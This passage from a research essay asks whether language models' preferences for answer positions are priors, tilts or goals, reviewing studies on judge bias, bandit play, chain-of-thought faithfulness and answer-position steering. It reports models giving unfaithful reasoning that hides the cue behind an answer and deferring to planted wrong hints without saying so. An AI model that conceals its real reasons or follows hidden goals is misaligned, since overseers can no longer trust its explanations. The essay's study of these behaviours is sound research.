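Some researchers treat the pursuit of a goal as a matter of degree and measure it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better than chance we can predict its actions if we assume it is trying to achieve some outcome. In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

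A judge with a 3-to-1 lean towards A picks A 75% of the time when the two answers are equally good, so the formula gives it a score of 0.13 for the goal of choosing A. But a judge with the same lean because of an answer prior or a response bias would get the same score.

MacDermott and colleagues recognize this problem. If the outcome is just the system's own action, any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for some goal. They say measuring a language model against the text it produces "would not be very insightful". Researchers must choose an outcome beyond the action itself, such as which of two answers a website publishes, and be able to run different policies in the environment to see how the outcome changes.

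Longer tasks can also provide more evidence. A task of ten moves, each in one of four directions, has a maximum score of 13.9, about twenty times the maximum for a single choice between two answers. But the score still applies only to the situations the researchers measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that changing the situation could distinguish real goals from spurious ones that merely correlate with them. The three tests above are based on the same reasoning.

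Their measure also mixes willingness with ability, since a mouse with a poor sense of smell would score low however much it wanted cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

One study estimated a model's abilities by having it do parts of a task separately. In one task, models measured blocks with an unreliable ruler and then had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models measured a block repeatedly when estimating its height was the whole task, but they took fewer measurements and often chose worse blocks when it was only the first step in building a tower. None of the eight models tested, all available in early 2025, was fully goal-directed on every task.

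Suppose a judge would pick the better of two answers 90% of the time if it fully used its ability to assess each answer separately. If it picks the better answer only 80% of the time, and guessing would get 50%, it achieves 30 of the 40 possible percentage points above guessing, for a score of 0.75. Position bias could explain the shortfall, but the score can't be used to tell whether the bias is a prior, a tilt or a goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well models pursue the goal in their instructions, and say they do not assess other goals a model might have. To measure pursuit of A, researchers would have to define a score for getting A chosen and separately measure how well the model can do the steps involved.

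Another of their experiments is closer to the obstacle test. Models had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded whether the models tried again. This measures persistence, but a model can persist mechanically. In the height-estimation task, weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, and the researchers note that habit and deliberation can't be distinguished by counting measurements. An obstacle should therefore require the model to do something new, not just repeat what it was already doing.

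### Is there a fact to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods could reveal an objective property of a system. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a particular way of modelling the system fits it, and that if we look for goals, we will find them.

Some of their objections concern special cases. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse looking for it is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for reaching the black hole. These examples show that some situations can't reveal a goal, which is also true of ordinary quizzes, but they don't rule out that others can.

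Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a judge leans towards A, its goal could be for the first-listed answer to win, for the letter A to appear in its reply, or for either of these only in multiple-choice quizzes.

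Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the information wasn't there, since networks that did different tasks must have had weights that differed in some relevant way. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may explain the failure. They add that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese even though it registers only something yellow.

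They do say, though, that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its context, and they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice. In ordinary quizzes, the prior, the tilt and the goal all predict the same choices, so by this standard we may use whichever is convenient. When the question asks for the worse answer, or A is behind a lock, their predictions differ, so at least one will be wrong. Someone who thinks that goals are only a way of describing behaviour can therefore still care which description predicts the choices correctly in these cases.

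Predictions can also settle some questions about exactly what the goal is. When asked for the worse answer, a judge that wants the first-listed answer to win should choose the second, while a judge that wants A selected should still choose A. Putting different letters on the options can show whether the judge wants the letter or the place. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but this matters little to the people using a judge if it would act the same way under either version of the goal everywhere they use it.

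## Whether the preference yields to evidence, instructions and reasoning

A model that gives up option A when the evidence against it is strong could have either a prior or a weak goal, so this behavior alone does little to distinguish the two. It is more useful to know what changes the preference and by how much, and whether reasoning weakens the preference or merely outweighs it.

### Exam questions, with and without reasoning

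Li and colleagues put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and gave all four versions to eight models. These ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The models either gave a letter straight away or, when prompted with "Let's think step by step", wrote a chain of thought first. Half of the tests also put five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy with the right answer in its best position and in its worst.

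| Model | Letter only | Letter only, five examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
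| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Without examples, reasoning cut the average gap from about 8 points to about 3.5. The gap shrank in six of the eight models, stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2 and grew slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the models reasoned and also had examples, GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1 points, although Li and colleagues describe the bias in that condition as consistently low. The smallest model was more biased than the rest, which fits their claim that size reduces the bias, but when the models gave only a letter, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

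The gaps were often larger in other languages, even with reasoning. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, while GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. One possible explanation is that a model understands the options less well in some languages, so a positional preference of the same strength determines more of its answers. But GPT-5.2's gap was only 6.0 points in both Arabic and Japanese, and it seems unlikely that it understands those languages so much better than Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

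Reasoning can close the gap without weakening the lean, by making the model surer of the right answer. Suppose a model's lean triples the odds of A, and the right answer is at B. If the model answers at once and favours B by 2 to 1 on content, it picks A at odds of 3 to 2. If it works through the question first and then favours B by 20 to 1, it picks B at odds of 20 to 3, even though the lean still triples the odds of A.

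Li and colleagues' other experiment, in which only one of twenty documents was useful, gives some support to this explanation. They looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. In about two thirds of them, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had missed the most relevant one, and thinking helped because the model read the material better.

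The paper claims that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias", based on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. V4 already showed little position bias in its ordinary mode on the questions Li and colleagues used for the comparison, so only V3.2 had much room to improve.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* covers more developers. It tested eight reasoning models from six companies on the American law school admission test and found that shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. The five strongest models got 97% to 99% of the questions right. A model that gets 98% right in both orders can have changed its answer on at most 4% of the questions, so position can have little effect on the strong models, because their reasoning usually finds the answer. The result is weaker evidence about the study's two small models, which got only around 60%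 right, since a model at that level of accuracy could change many of its answers and still keep the same score. These two also wrote full chains of thought, having learned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but a chain of thought that often goes wrong may not protect as well against positional bias.

### Do solved examples change an expectation?

Li and colleagues found the largest gap after adding five solved questions as examples, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points when it had to give a letter straight away. If most of the example answers were at A, an answer prior could explain this, because the model would have learned from the examples where answers tend to be.

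Under the rule used earlier, which starts every letter with a tally of one, five examples with the right answer at A should move a model's expectation to odds of 6 to 1 for A over each other letter. That could overturn many of a weak model's judgments. If the examples were as balanced as possible, with two right answers at one letter and one at each of the others, the letter with two would be favored by only 3 to 2. Those odds would decide near-ties but could hardly create a gap of 57 points.

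Li and colleagues don't establish which case applies. They took the examples from earlier work and suggest that the answers "may not be evenly distributed" over the letters, but in their conclusion they attribute the worse bias to a *uniform* distribution. The examples also narrowed the gap in five of the eight models. This could happen if the models updated on the examples, since examples that favour one letter would partly cancel an existing lean towards another, but the results don't show that the models did so.

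The experiment by Turpin and others, which put every example's answer at A, is better evidence that the letters in the examples matter. But a model might just repeat the most common letter in its prompt, without any prior about where the correct answer is. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the examples were arranged to put their answers at A, but that the options in the real questions were shuffled. A model with an answer prior should then stop following the pattern, whereas one that merely repeats letters should keep choosing A.

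### When neither option is right

Exam questions have right answers, so a model's positional bias competes with its knowledge. On questions of taste, a model may have no preference between two options but still have to name one, and always naming the first is one way to choose.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that position preferences are often a learned strategy for expressing indifference. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders. The order determined the choice less often in larger models, but even the strongest sometimes chose the same letter both times. In the low-confidence pairs that the researchers sampled, GPT-4o often favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

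The paper's most intuitive example is a choice between a car and some money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o picked A in both orders, so it took the money in one and the car in the other. At $10,000 it took the money both times, and at $1,000 it took the car both times. The amount of money evidently affected its choice, and it defaulted to A only when the two options were close in value.

They also ran a test over the full set of outcomes. They assumed that each outcome has a value for the model that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and used these values to predict choices that they had held back. If *μ* is an outcome's average value and *σ* is its spread, then

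*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the standardized difference into a probability. The predictions were markedly better when Mazeika and colleagues averaged each pair's results over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. They take this as strong evidence that "always A" means indifference.

The evidence is weaker than that. Averaging would improve the predictions for any model with a steady lean towards one letter, because the lean helps *x* in one order and *y* in the other, and largely cancels out. The car example has the same problem. Suppose GPT-4o always gives the more likely answer, its lean triples the odds of A, and at $3,000 it favours the car by 2 to 1. It will pick A in both orders, and recording its choice as a 50–50 split erases its preference for the car. At $10,000 it might favour the money by 10 to 1, which is enough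 to overcome the same lean.

The two accounts make different predictions within the range of sums where the model always picks A. If A is a way of expressing indifference, the log-odds of A should stay about the same as the sum rises from $2,500 to $3,500. If the lean toward A adds to a real preference, they should shift steadily with the sum, even though the printed answer doesn't change.

Even if Mazeika and colleagues are right, the model's answer need not be an attempt to communicate indifference. The model could be using the heuristic "If the two look equally good, say A", just as a person might take the top shirt from a pile of identical ones without meaning to signal anything.

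### How close the options have to be

Buchanan and Foster measured log-odds directly in seven open models choosing between two investments described by expected return and risk. Position decided more of the choices when the investments were closer in appeal. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, position decided none of 1,260 pairs. When the higher return came with more risk, it decided 14% of pairs. When the researchers matched the two investments to be about equally attractive, it decided 42%.

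The average pull of the content, in log-odds, was 6.1 in the first group, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. A moderate lean would produce this pattern. If the lean of a judge comparing two essays works the same way, position should decide many of the close pairs and few of the lopsided ones. But the pattern fits a prior, a tilt and a weak goal equally well.

Their test with two *identical* investments tells us more. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 gave virtually the same letter every time, whereas Llama 3.1 8B gave its likelier letter only 58% of the probability on average. An expectation about where the better investment is can't justify either choice, since neither investment is better. (A model could still apply such an expectation without noticing that the two are the same.)

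Small changes in wording also had large effects on these identical pairs. Ministral 3 gave its more likely letter 96% of the probability with the standard prompt, but 64% when the researchers presented the same facts in a compact list. Gemma 2's figure rose from 60% to 91% when they replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms such as "select". Neither change gives information about where the better option is, so a model with an answer prior had no reason to revise it. Changing synonyms should not affect a goal of choosing A either. These results fit better with a tilt or a heuristic that depends on the form of the prompt.

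### Learning from wins and losses

A model can also get evidence from experience. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a "two-armed bandit", a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two options without knowing how often each gives a reward. The options were Planet X and Planet Y, and the reward was gold coins. Each prompt listed the results so far, and the model replied with a single letter. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each setting.

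In one version, both planets gave coins 25% of the time. The models almost always tried planet X first and then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its games, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After a round with no coins, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. People in an earlier experiment split their choices 49% to 51% on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between people. The models' overall splits were also often close to even, but the standard deviation between games was 40 points or more in most of the settings the researchers describe. It would be 50 points if every game used only one planet and half of the games used X.

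Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that the models amplify a small positional bias into a persistent choice. That fits Gemini, which chose X 61% of the time at the least random setting, better than it fits DeepSeek. At one setting DeepSeek's choices split evenly between X and Y, although it had almost always started with X, so it must have settled on Y in many games. It kept choosing the same planet within a game, but early luck seems to have influenced which planet more than position did.

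This is some evidence against a goal of choosing X. The planets paid equally well, so a model with that goal could have stayed on X at no cost. (It didn't know they were equal, however, and a few early losses could have persuaded a model with a weak preference for X to leave.)

The researchers explain the stubbornness with a standard model of learning. The value *V* of the chosen planet moves towards each new result *r* at a learning rate *A*:

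new *V* = old *V* + *A* × (*r* − old *V*)

The log-odds of choosing Y are then *τ* × (*V* of Y − *V* of X), so a larger *τ* makes the choice more predictable. With equal planets, the fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and *τ* was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed.

However, slow learning and predictable choices can't fully explain the models' behaviour. If a win counts as 1, a planet that wins a quarter of the time settles at a value of about 0.25, while an untried planet stays at 0. With *τ* = 5, the formula predicts that the player will stay with the familiar planet about 78% of the time, but DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of their losses. The formula also starts both planets at 0, which makes them equally likely to be chosen first, but the models nearly always chose X. It has no term for a preference for X or for repeating the last answer,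 though the researchers suggest adding one for repetition.

In the other version, X won 75% of the time and Y 25%. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose X in 95% of rounds, GPT-4.1 in 96% and Gemini in 98%. Gemini won 74.2 times per game, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. These results are consistent with learning, but X was also the planet that the models tried first, so a model that repeated its first answer would have done as well. The researchers would need to make Y the better planet to test whether the preference yields to evidence. DeepSeek's games with equal planets suggest that it would often switch, but they can't show how much evidence it would need.

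### When reasoning makes the lean stronger

Reasoning usually narrowed the gap on exam questions, but Buchanan and Foster got a different result when they had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing an investment. For each model, they estimated a position coefficient, which is how much being first adds to an option's log-odds, and a scale coefficient, which is how much one unit of value adds. A unit is roughly one percentage point of expected return.

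| Model | Position, no reasoning | Position, with reasoning | Scale, no reasoning | Scale, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 0.098 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 0.311 | 0.608 |

For Llama, being listed first multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.2 without reasoning and by about 14 with it. Reasoning may simply have made the model more decisive. In that case it would respond more strongly to everything, and its position and scale coefficients should grow by the same factor. Dividing the position coefficient by the scale coefficient cancels that factor and gives the value of the first position in points of return.

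That worth rose from 4.5 to 14.4 points for Llama, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral, and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma. Greater decisiveness therefore explains part of the growth in Llama and Ministral, but almost none in Gemma, whose scale coefficient hardly changed.

Qwen3-8B's change of sign is weaker evidence than it appears, because the direction of its preference already depended on which investments it was comparing. Without reasoning, its coefficient was 0.305 on the main set of investment pairs but averaged about −1 on ten randomly drawn sets.

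The other three results need some caution too. Buchanan and Foster report no margins of error for the position coefficients with reasoning, and don't say how many choices changed with the order. A chain of thought tends to settle the answer before the model prints the letter. Once the model has written that the first investment is better, it is almost certain to print A, so a modest number of explanations that reached different conclusions in the two orders could produce a large coefficient.

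Still, that would be a real effect of order on the reasoning, and the simplest kind of response bias doesn't easily explain it. A bias that added a fixed amount to the score of A just before the answer should add the same amount however much text came first. In these models, the preference seems to arise during the reasoning. The models may discuss the first option first and then produce reasons to stay with it, or their reasoning may justify a choice they were already inclined to make. Buchanan and Foster mention both possibilities but don't test them.

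These results are compatible with the exam results because the two studies measured different things. If reasoning strengthens a lean from 3:1 to 14:1, but also strengthens the case for the right answer from 2:1 to 50:1, the model gets more questions right even though its lean has grown. Reasoning can find the correct answer to an exam question, but a choice between more return and less risk has no correct answer, so reasoning may produce good arguments for whichever option the model starts with.

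### Judges that reason, and judges told to be fair

Judging which of two answers people would prefer is more subjective than answering an exam question, but less so than stating a personal taste. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave this task to reasoning models and to ordinary models from the same families in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, and concluded that reasoning models prefer the later option.

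DeepSeek-R1 favoured the last answer on all four sets of human preferences. On one of them, Emerton-DPO, it agreed with people 60% of the time when their preferred answer came first and 85% of the time when it came last. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model in that family, favoured the last answer much more strongly, with 39% agreement when the preferred answer came first and 93% when it came last. On the same data, Llama 3.3 favoured the first answer (90% against 65%), while a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning favoured the last (61% against 72%). That version slightly favoured the first answer on another set. So the reasoning models had weaker position preferences than their ordinary counterparts on Emerton-DPO, and favouring the last answer is not unique to reasoning models.

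Some of this preference could come from patterns in chains of thought. When Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, reasoning models became more likely to choose the second. In a chain of thought, the text after "wait" often corrects the text before it. A model that has learned this might expect the second answer to be better than the first, which would be an answer prior. It might equally have learned to favour whatever follows the phrase, without expecting it to be better.

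The researchers also tried to reduce the judges' biases with instructions. Using a system prompt to warn the judges about known weaknesses reduced bias by up to 19% on questions of preference and 14% on questions of fact. Asking the judges to check their own reasoning reduced it by up to 10% on questions of preference and 16% on questions of fact. But these are the largest reductions across several kinds of bias, including a tendency to follow a claimed majority, so they don't show how much the position preference itself weakened.

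Training against the bias can work better, at least in a narrow setting. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk and penalized it for treating identical investments differently. On new pairs of identical investments, the letter it favored then received between 50% and 51% of the probability, down from 58%. An earlier version of the training, without that penalty, had left the figure at 70% for one of the two attitudes to risk, so learning an attitude to risk did not reliably remove the bias. Such training could remove a prior, a tilt or a goal, so its success doesn't identify which one the model had.

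Asking the model which answer is worse would be more informative. DeepSeek-V3 picked the second answer as better in about 77% of its judgments on Emerton-DPO, averaged over the two orders. If it has a prior that the better answer comes second, it should name the second answer as worse only about 23% of the time. If its output is biased towards the second slot regardless of the question, or it has a goal of selecting that slot, the figure should stay near 77%.

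A second useful check would be to tell the model how the options were ordered. Mazeika and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, asked only for the preferred option in their prompts and didn't mention how the list was arranged. The prompts therefore contained no evidence against an answer prior, so the lean's persistence in those experiments doesn't show that it would persist if the model were told the order was random.

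## Whether models act to reach the favoured position

The maze agent reached its corner by a different series of turns in each maze. A language model that prints the letter A does nothing comparable, but models also write out their reasoning, compose lists and carry out longer tasks. In each of these, a model could work towards a position instead of just naming it. It might skew its reasoning to support the favoured option, or arrange a list so that the right answer lands in a favoured place. It might also give something up to get the favoured option, which would be the best evidence of a goal, as long as the model had no reason to expect the right answer in that position.

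### Arguing for the favoured option

In the 2023 experiment by Turpin and others, where every solved example had its answer at A, the models also explained their answers. When they wrongly chose A on a new question, they argued for A and didn't mention the pattern.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran a similar test with some of the same questions on newer models, including some trained to reason. For comparison, they also tried more noticeable cues, such as a mark beside the right answer in every example. When a cue had changed a model's answer, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the cue. The reasoning models' chains of thought mentioned relying on the marks more often than the other models' did. But chains of thought from both kinds of model rarely mentioned that the right answer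 had always come first.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A mark could be a legitimate hint, whereas an answer's place in the list looks arbitrary. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives examples of models mentioning such a mark, a black square beside the right answer. A Qwen model's own analysis pointed to A but the square pointed to C, and the model decided to "trust the process". A Gemini model wrote that its calculation showed A was correct, but that the user seemed to want the marked option. Gemini treated the square as an instruction, while Qwen may have treated it as evidence about the right answer. Neither wrote anything suggesting that it wanted the marked option for its own sake.

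The models' failure to mention position doesn't show that they were hiding a goal, because a response bias could influence a choice without becoming one of the model's reasons. The model would then have nothing to report. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that models justify answers that come from unstated biases even when nobody has planted a cue, and that thinking models still do this, though less often.

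Two different processes could produce a one-sided argument for A. The model might lean towards A before it starts to reason, and then write the kind of explanation that usually goes with that answer. Or it might be trying to get A chosen and looking for arguments that lead there. Researchers can't tell which happened from a single explanation, but they could test for the difference by inserting a decisive argument for B halfway through the reasoning. A model that was only continuing a one-sided explanation might accept the new argument and choose B. A model pursuing A should look for a way round it, and find a different way round when the researchers insert a different argument.

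Models sometimes give the favoured answer even though their chain of thought doesn't support it. In a second experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues asked models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera, with cues such as hints, marks and the order of the options. One model wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than the door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues' maths models also contradicted their reasoning when they worked out the right number and then chose A. If a model were using its reasoning to reach A, we would expect the reasoning to favour A. A late switch looks more like a habit or bias that takes effect when the model gives its answer.

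### Newer models and a weaker pull

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the fixed-position test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. Each prompt included three solved examples, all with the right answer at B. When the right answer to the new question was somewhere else, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. The small changes in accuracy were also the opposite of what a pull towards B would produce. Gemini's accuracy was 7 points below its baseline when the right answer was at B and 10 points above it when it wasn't.

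None of the explanations mentioned position, but here there was almost nothing to admit, since position had changed so few answers.

The result is weak evidence about whether these models have answer priors, because three examples shouldn't change a sensible model's answer. Under the counting rule used earlier, three right answers at B make B four times as likely as any other letter. The models got about nine in ten of the questions right without the trick. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, a model's reasoning therefore makes its own answer 27 times as likely as B. After allowing for the examples, its own answer should still be about 7 times as likely as B.

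Models responded much more strongly when the prompt directly stated which option was correct. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The models may have believed the hint or just deferred to the user.

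### Thinking longer when the answer is in the wrong place

The length of a model's reasoning can also serve its preferences. Someone who rechecks a restaurant bill only when the total is higher than they hoped will tend to end up with low totals, even if they do each sum honestly. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports something like this in models that estimate quantities. When a model's first estimate fell on the disfavoured side of a threshold, the model reasoned for longer and made more separate estimates.

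Position can have a similar effect. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. Several models thought for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

This looks like reluctance to choose the second slot, but an answer prior would have the same effect on thinking time. Suppose a judge expects the better design to come first at odds of 3 to 1, each step of its reasoning doubles the odds of the design that is really better, and it stops at 20 to 1. If the better design comes first, the odds go from 3 to 6, 12 and 24, so the judge stops after three steps. If it comes second, the judge starts at 1 to 3 against it and needs six steps to get past 20 to 1. The judge thinks twice as long without wanting either slot to win. If researchers convinced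 it that the order was random, the difference should disappear. (On this simple account its final confidence would be about the same in both orders, so the lower confidence needs some further explanation, such as a limit on how long it is willing to think.)

*Tampered ML* also checked whether the models' correct choices were due to position alone. For pairs where a model had picked the sound design in only one order, Claude Opus 4.7 checked the reasons the model gave when it was right. Among the more capable models, over 86% of these explanations identified the planted flaw. For Opus 4.6 the figure was 92.0%, although its position bias was among the most visible. So when these models were right, they had usually found the flaw rather than just picked a position and made up a reason. The order of the designs affected whether they found the flaw or how much weight they gave it.

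If a model used its reasoning to reach a favoured position, more room to write should help it do so. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found the opposite for models that pick the best of several candidate answers to questions about a video. The models chose the first option too often when their replies were terse, but in the longer format the excess was not significant in any of ten combinations of model and test. Lower accuracy in the terse format can't fully explain the difference, because on one test the two formats were within 0.11 percentage points of each other in accuracy and the terse replies were still biased.

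Longer replies don't reliably remove a position preference. Buchanan and Foster's small models mostly showed a stronger one after reasoning. In *Selecting or Solving?*, even the most capable models still tended to avoid the last option.

### Writing the right answer into a favoured place

To put the right answer at B, a model writing a quiz must write a wrong option first, then the right one, then two more wrong ones. This short sequence of actions leads to a position, so it is closer to the mouse's route than answering a quiz, where the model can choose B by printing one letter.

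*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* studied ten language models as they wrote questions on school subjects and news articles. Each prompt for the school subjects called for 40 four-option questions on a topic. Besides the preferences for B and C mentioned earlier, Llama models often put the right answer at A, and almost every model underused D. The preference also varied by subject, and in mathematics most models tended to put the right answer at A.

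The researchers then had the models write the options without letter labels. The table shows how often the models put the right answer first on the school subjects.

| Model | With letters | Without letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

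Nine of the ten models put the right answer first significantly more often without letters. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put it third 48.5% of the time without letters.

If a model's goal were to put the right answer in second place, removing the option letters shouldn't matter. The goal could instead be to put the right answer beside the letter B, which is impossible without letters. A simpler explanation is that the placement is a formatting habit. The right answer would come most naturally after a question, so a model would tend to write it first unless the familiar layout of a quiz prompted it to begin with a wrong option.

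The preference also weakened, to varying degrees, when the researchers told the models to spread the right answers roughly evenly over the letters. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro did so almost perfectly on the news questions, while smaller models still struggled. These two models might still have had a weak goal that they dropped when told to, but they showed no sign of trying to keep their favoured positions.

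### Can the position be predicted before the options exist?

The same researchers tested whether a model has settled on a position before it writes any options. They recorded the model's activations while it wrote the question, and trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from them which letter would later be correct. In every model they tested, the probe did better than both random guessing and always naming the most common letter. It generally did best with activations from the last words of the question.

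So the activations contain some information about where the answer will go. But the researchers' main test of this used the prompt that asked for an even spread, and the models wrote their questions in batches. After right answers at A, C and B, D is the obvious next choice for a model following that prompt. Its activations could predict D because they record which letters it has already used.

The probes may also be picking up on the subject matter. If right answers in mathematics tend to be at A, a probe that detects a mathematics question can predict the position more accurately, even if the model has planned nothing. The probes also worked to some extent with the ordinary prompt, which doesn't tell the model to keep count, but the subject could have helped there too. To rule out both explanations, researchers could have the model write one question at a time on a single topic and compare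 the probe with a prediction based only on the question's text.

Steering provides more direct evidence that these activations affect where the model puts the right answer. The researchers took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had put the right answer at A. They calculated the average difference between its activations for answers at B and at A, and added a multiple of this difference to its activations near the end of the question. At the best setting, 22.2% of the answers moved from A to B. Random changes of the same size moved about 8% to 10%.

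The way the answer moved matters for the goal reading. One question was about the name for the study of interactions between organisms and their environment. The model originally listed "Ecology" first and "Biology" second. After steering, it listed "Biology" first and "Ecology" second, and correctly gave B as the answer. A model that planned to put the right answer at B would rearrange the options in this way.

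In another case, the model left the correct answer, "heat of fusion", at A but gave the answer as B, so steering had changed the letter but not the arrangement of the options. Sometimes steering changed the question or its options. A question about the largest desert became one about the largest continent, with "Asia" at B. A question about the largest island kept its wording, but its options became four oceans.

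The paper doesn't report how often each of these happened, so we can't tell whether steering usually changes a plan or just the final letter. The researchers don't claim that the models plan explicitly.

Even the ecology case is compatible with a template such as "one wrong option, then the right one". Researchers could test for something more flexible by requiring the options to be in alphabetical order. To put "Ecology" at B, a model would then need one wrong option that comes earlier in the alphabet and two that come later, and it would need different ones for "Photosynthesis". A model that still put its answers at B, without being asked to, would be reaching the same position through a different choice of wrong options each time.

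### Whether preferences work as incentives

A model can prefer one outcome to another when asked and still do nothing to bring about the one it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with preferences much more serious than a preference for A. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. They fitted a value to each outcome, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these values predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices.

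They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

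If the models cared about bringing about their preferred outcomes, they should have written better texts for those outcomes, but they did not. Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (margin of error 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. In a separate comparison, models wrote no better when promised that 1,000 lives would be saved than in a competition with no stated prize.

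The models could have written better texts. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for maximum effort, the models' texts won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised outcomes also affected the models' writing. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts from a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't make the preferred outcomes any more motivating.

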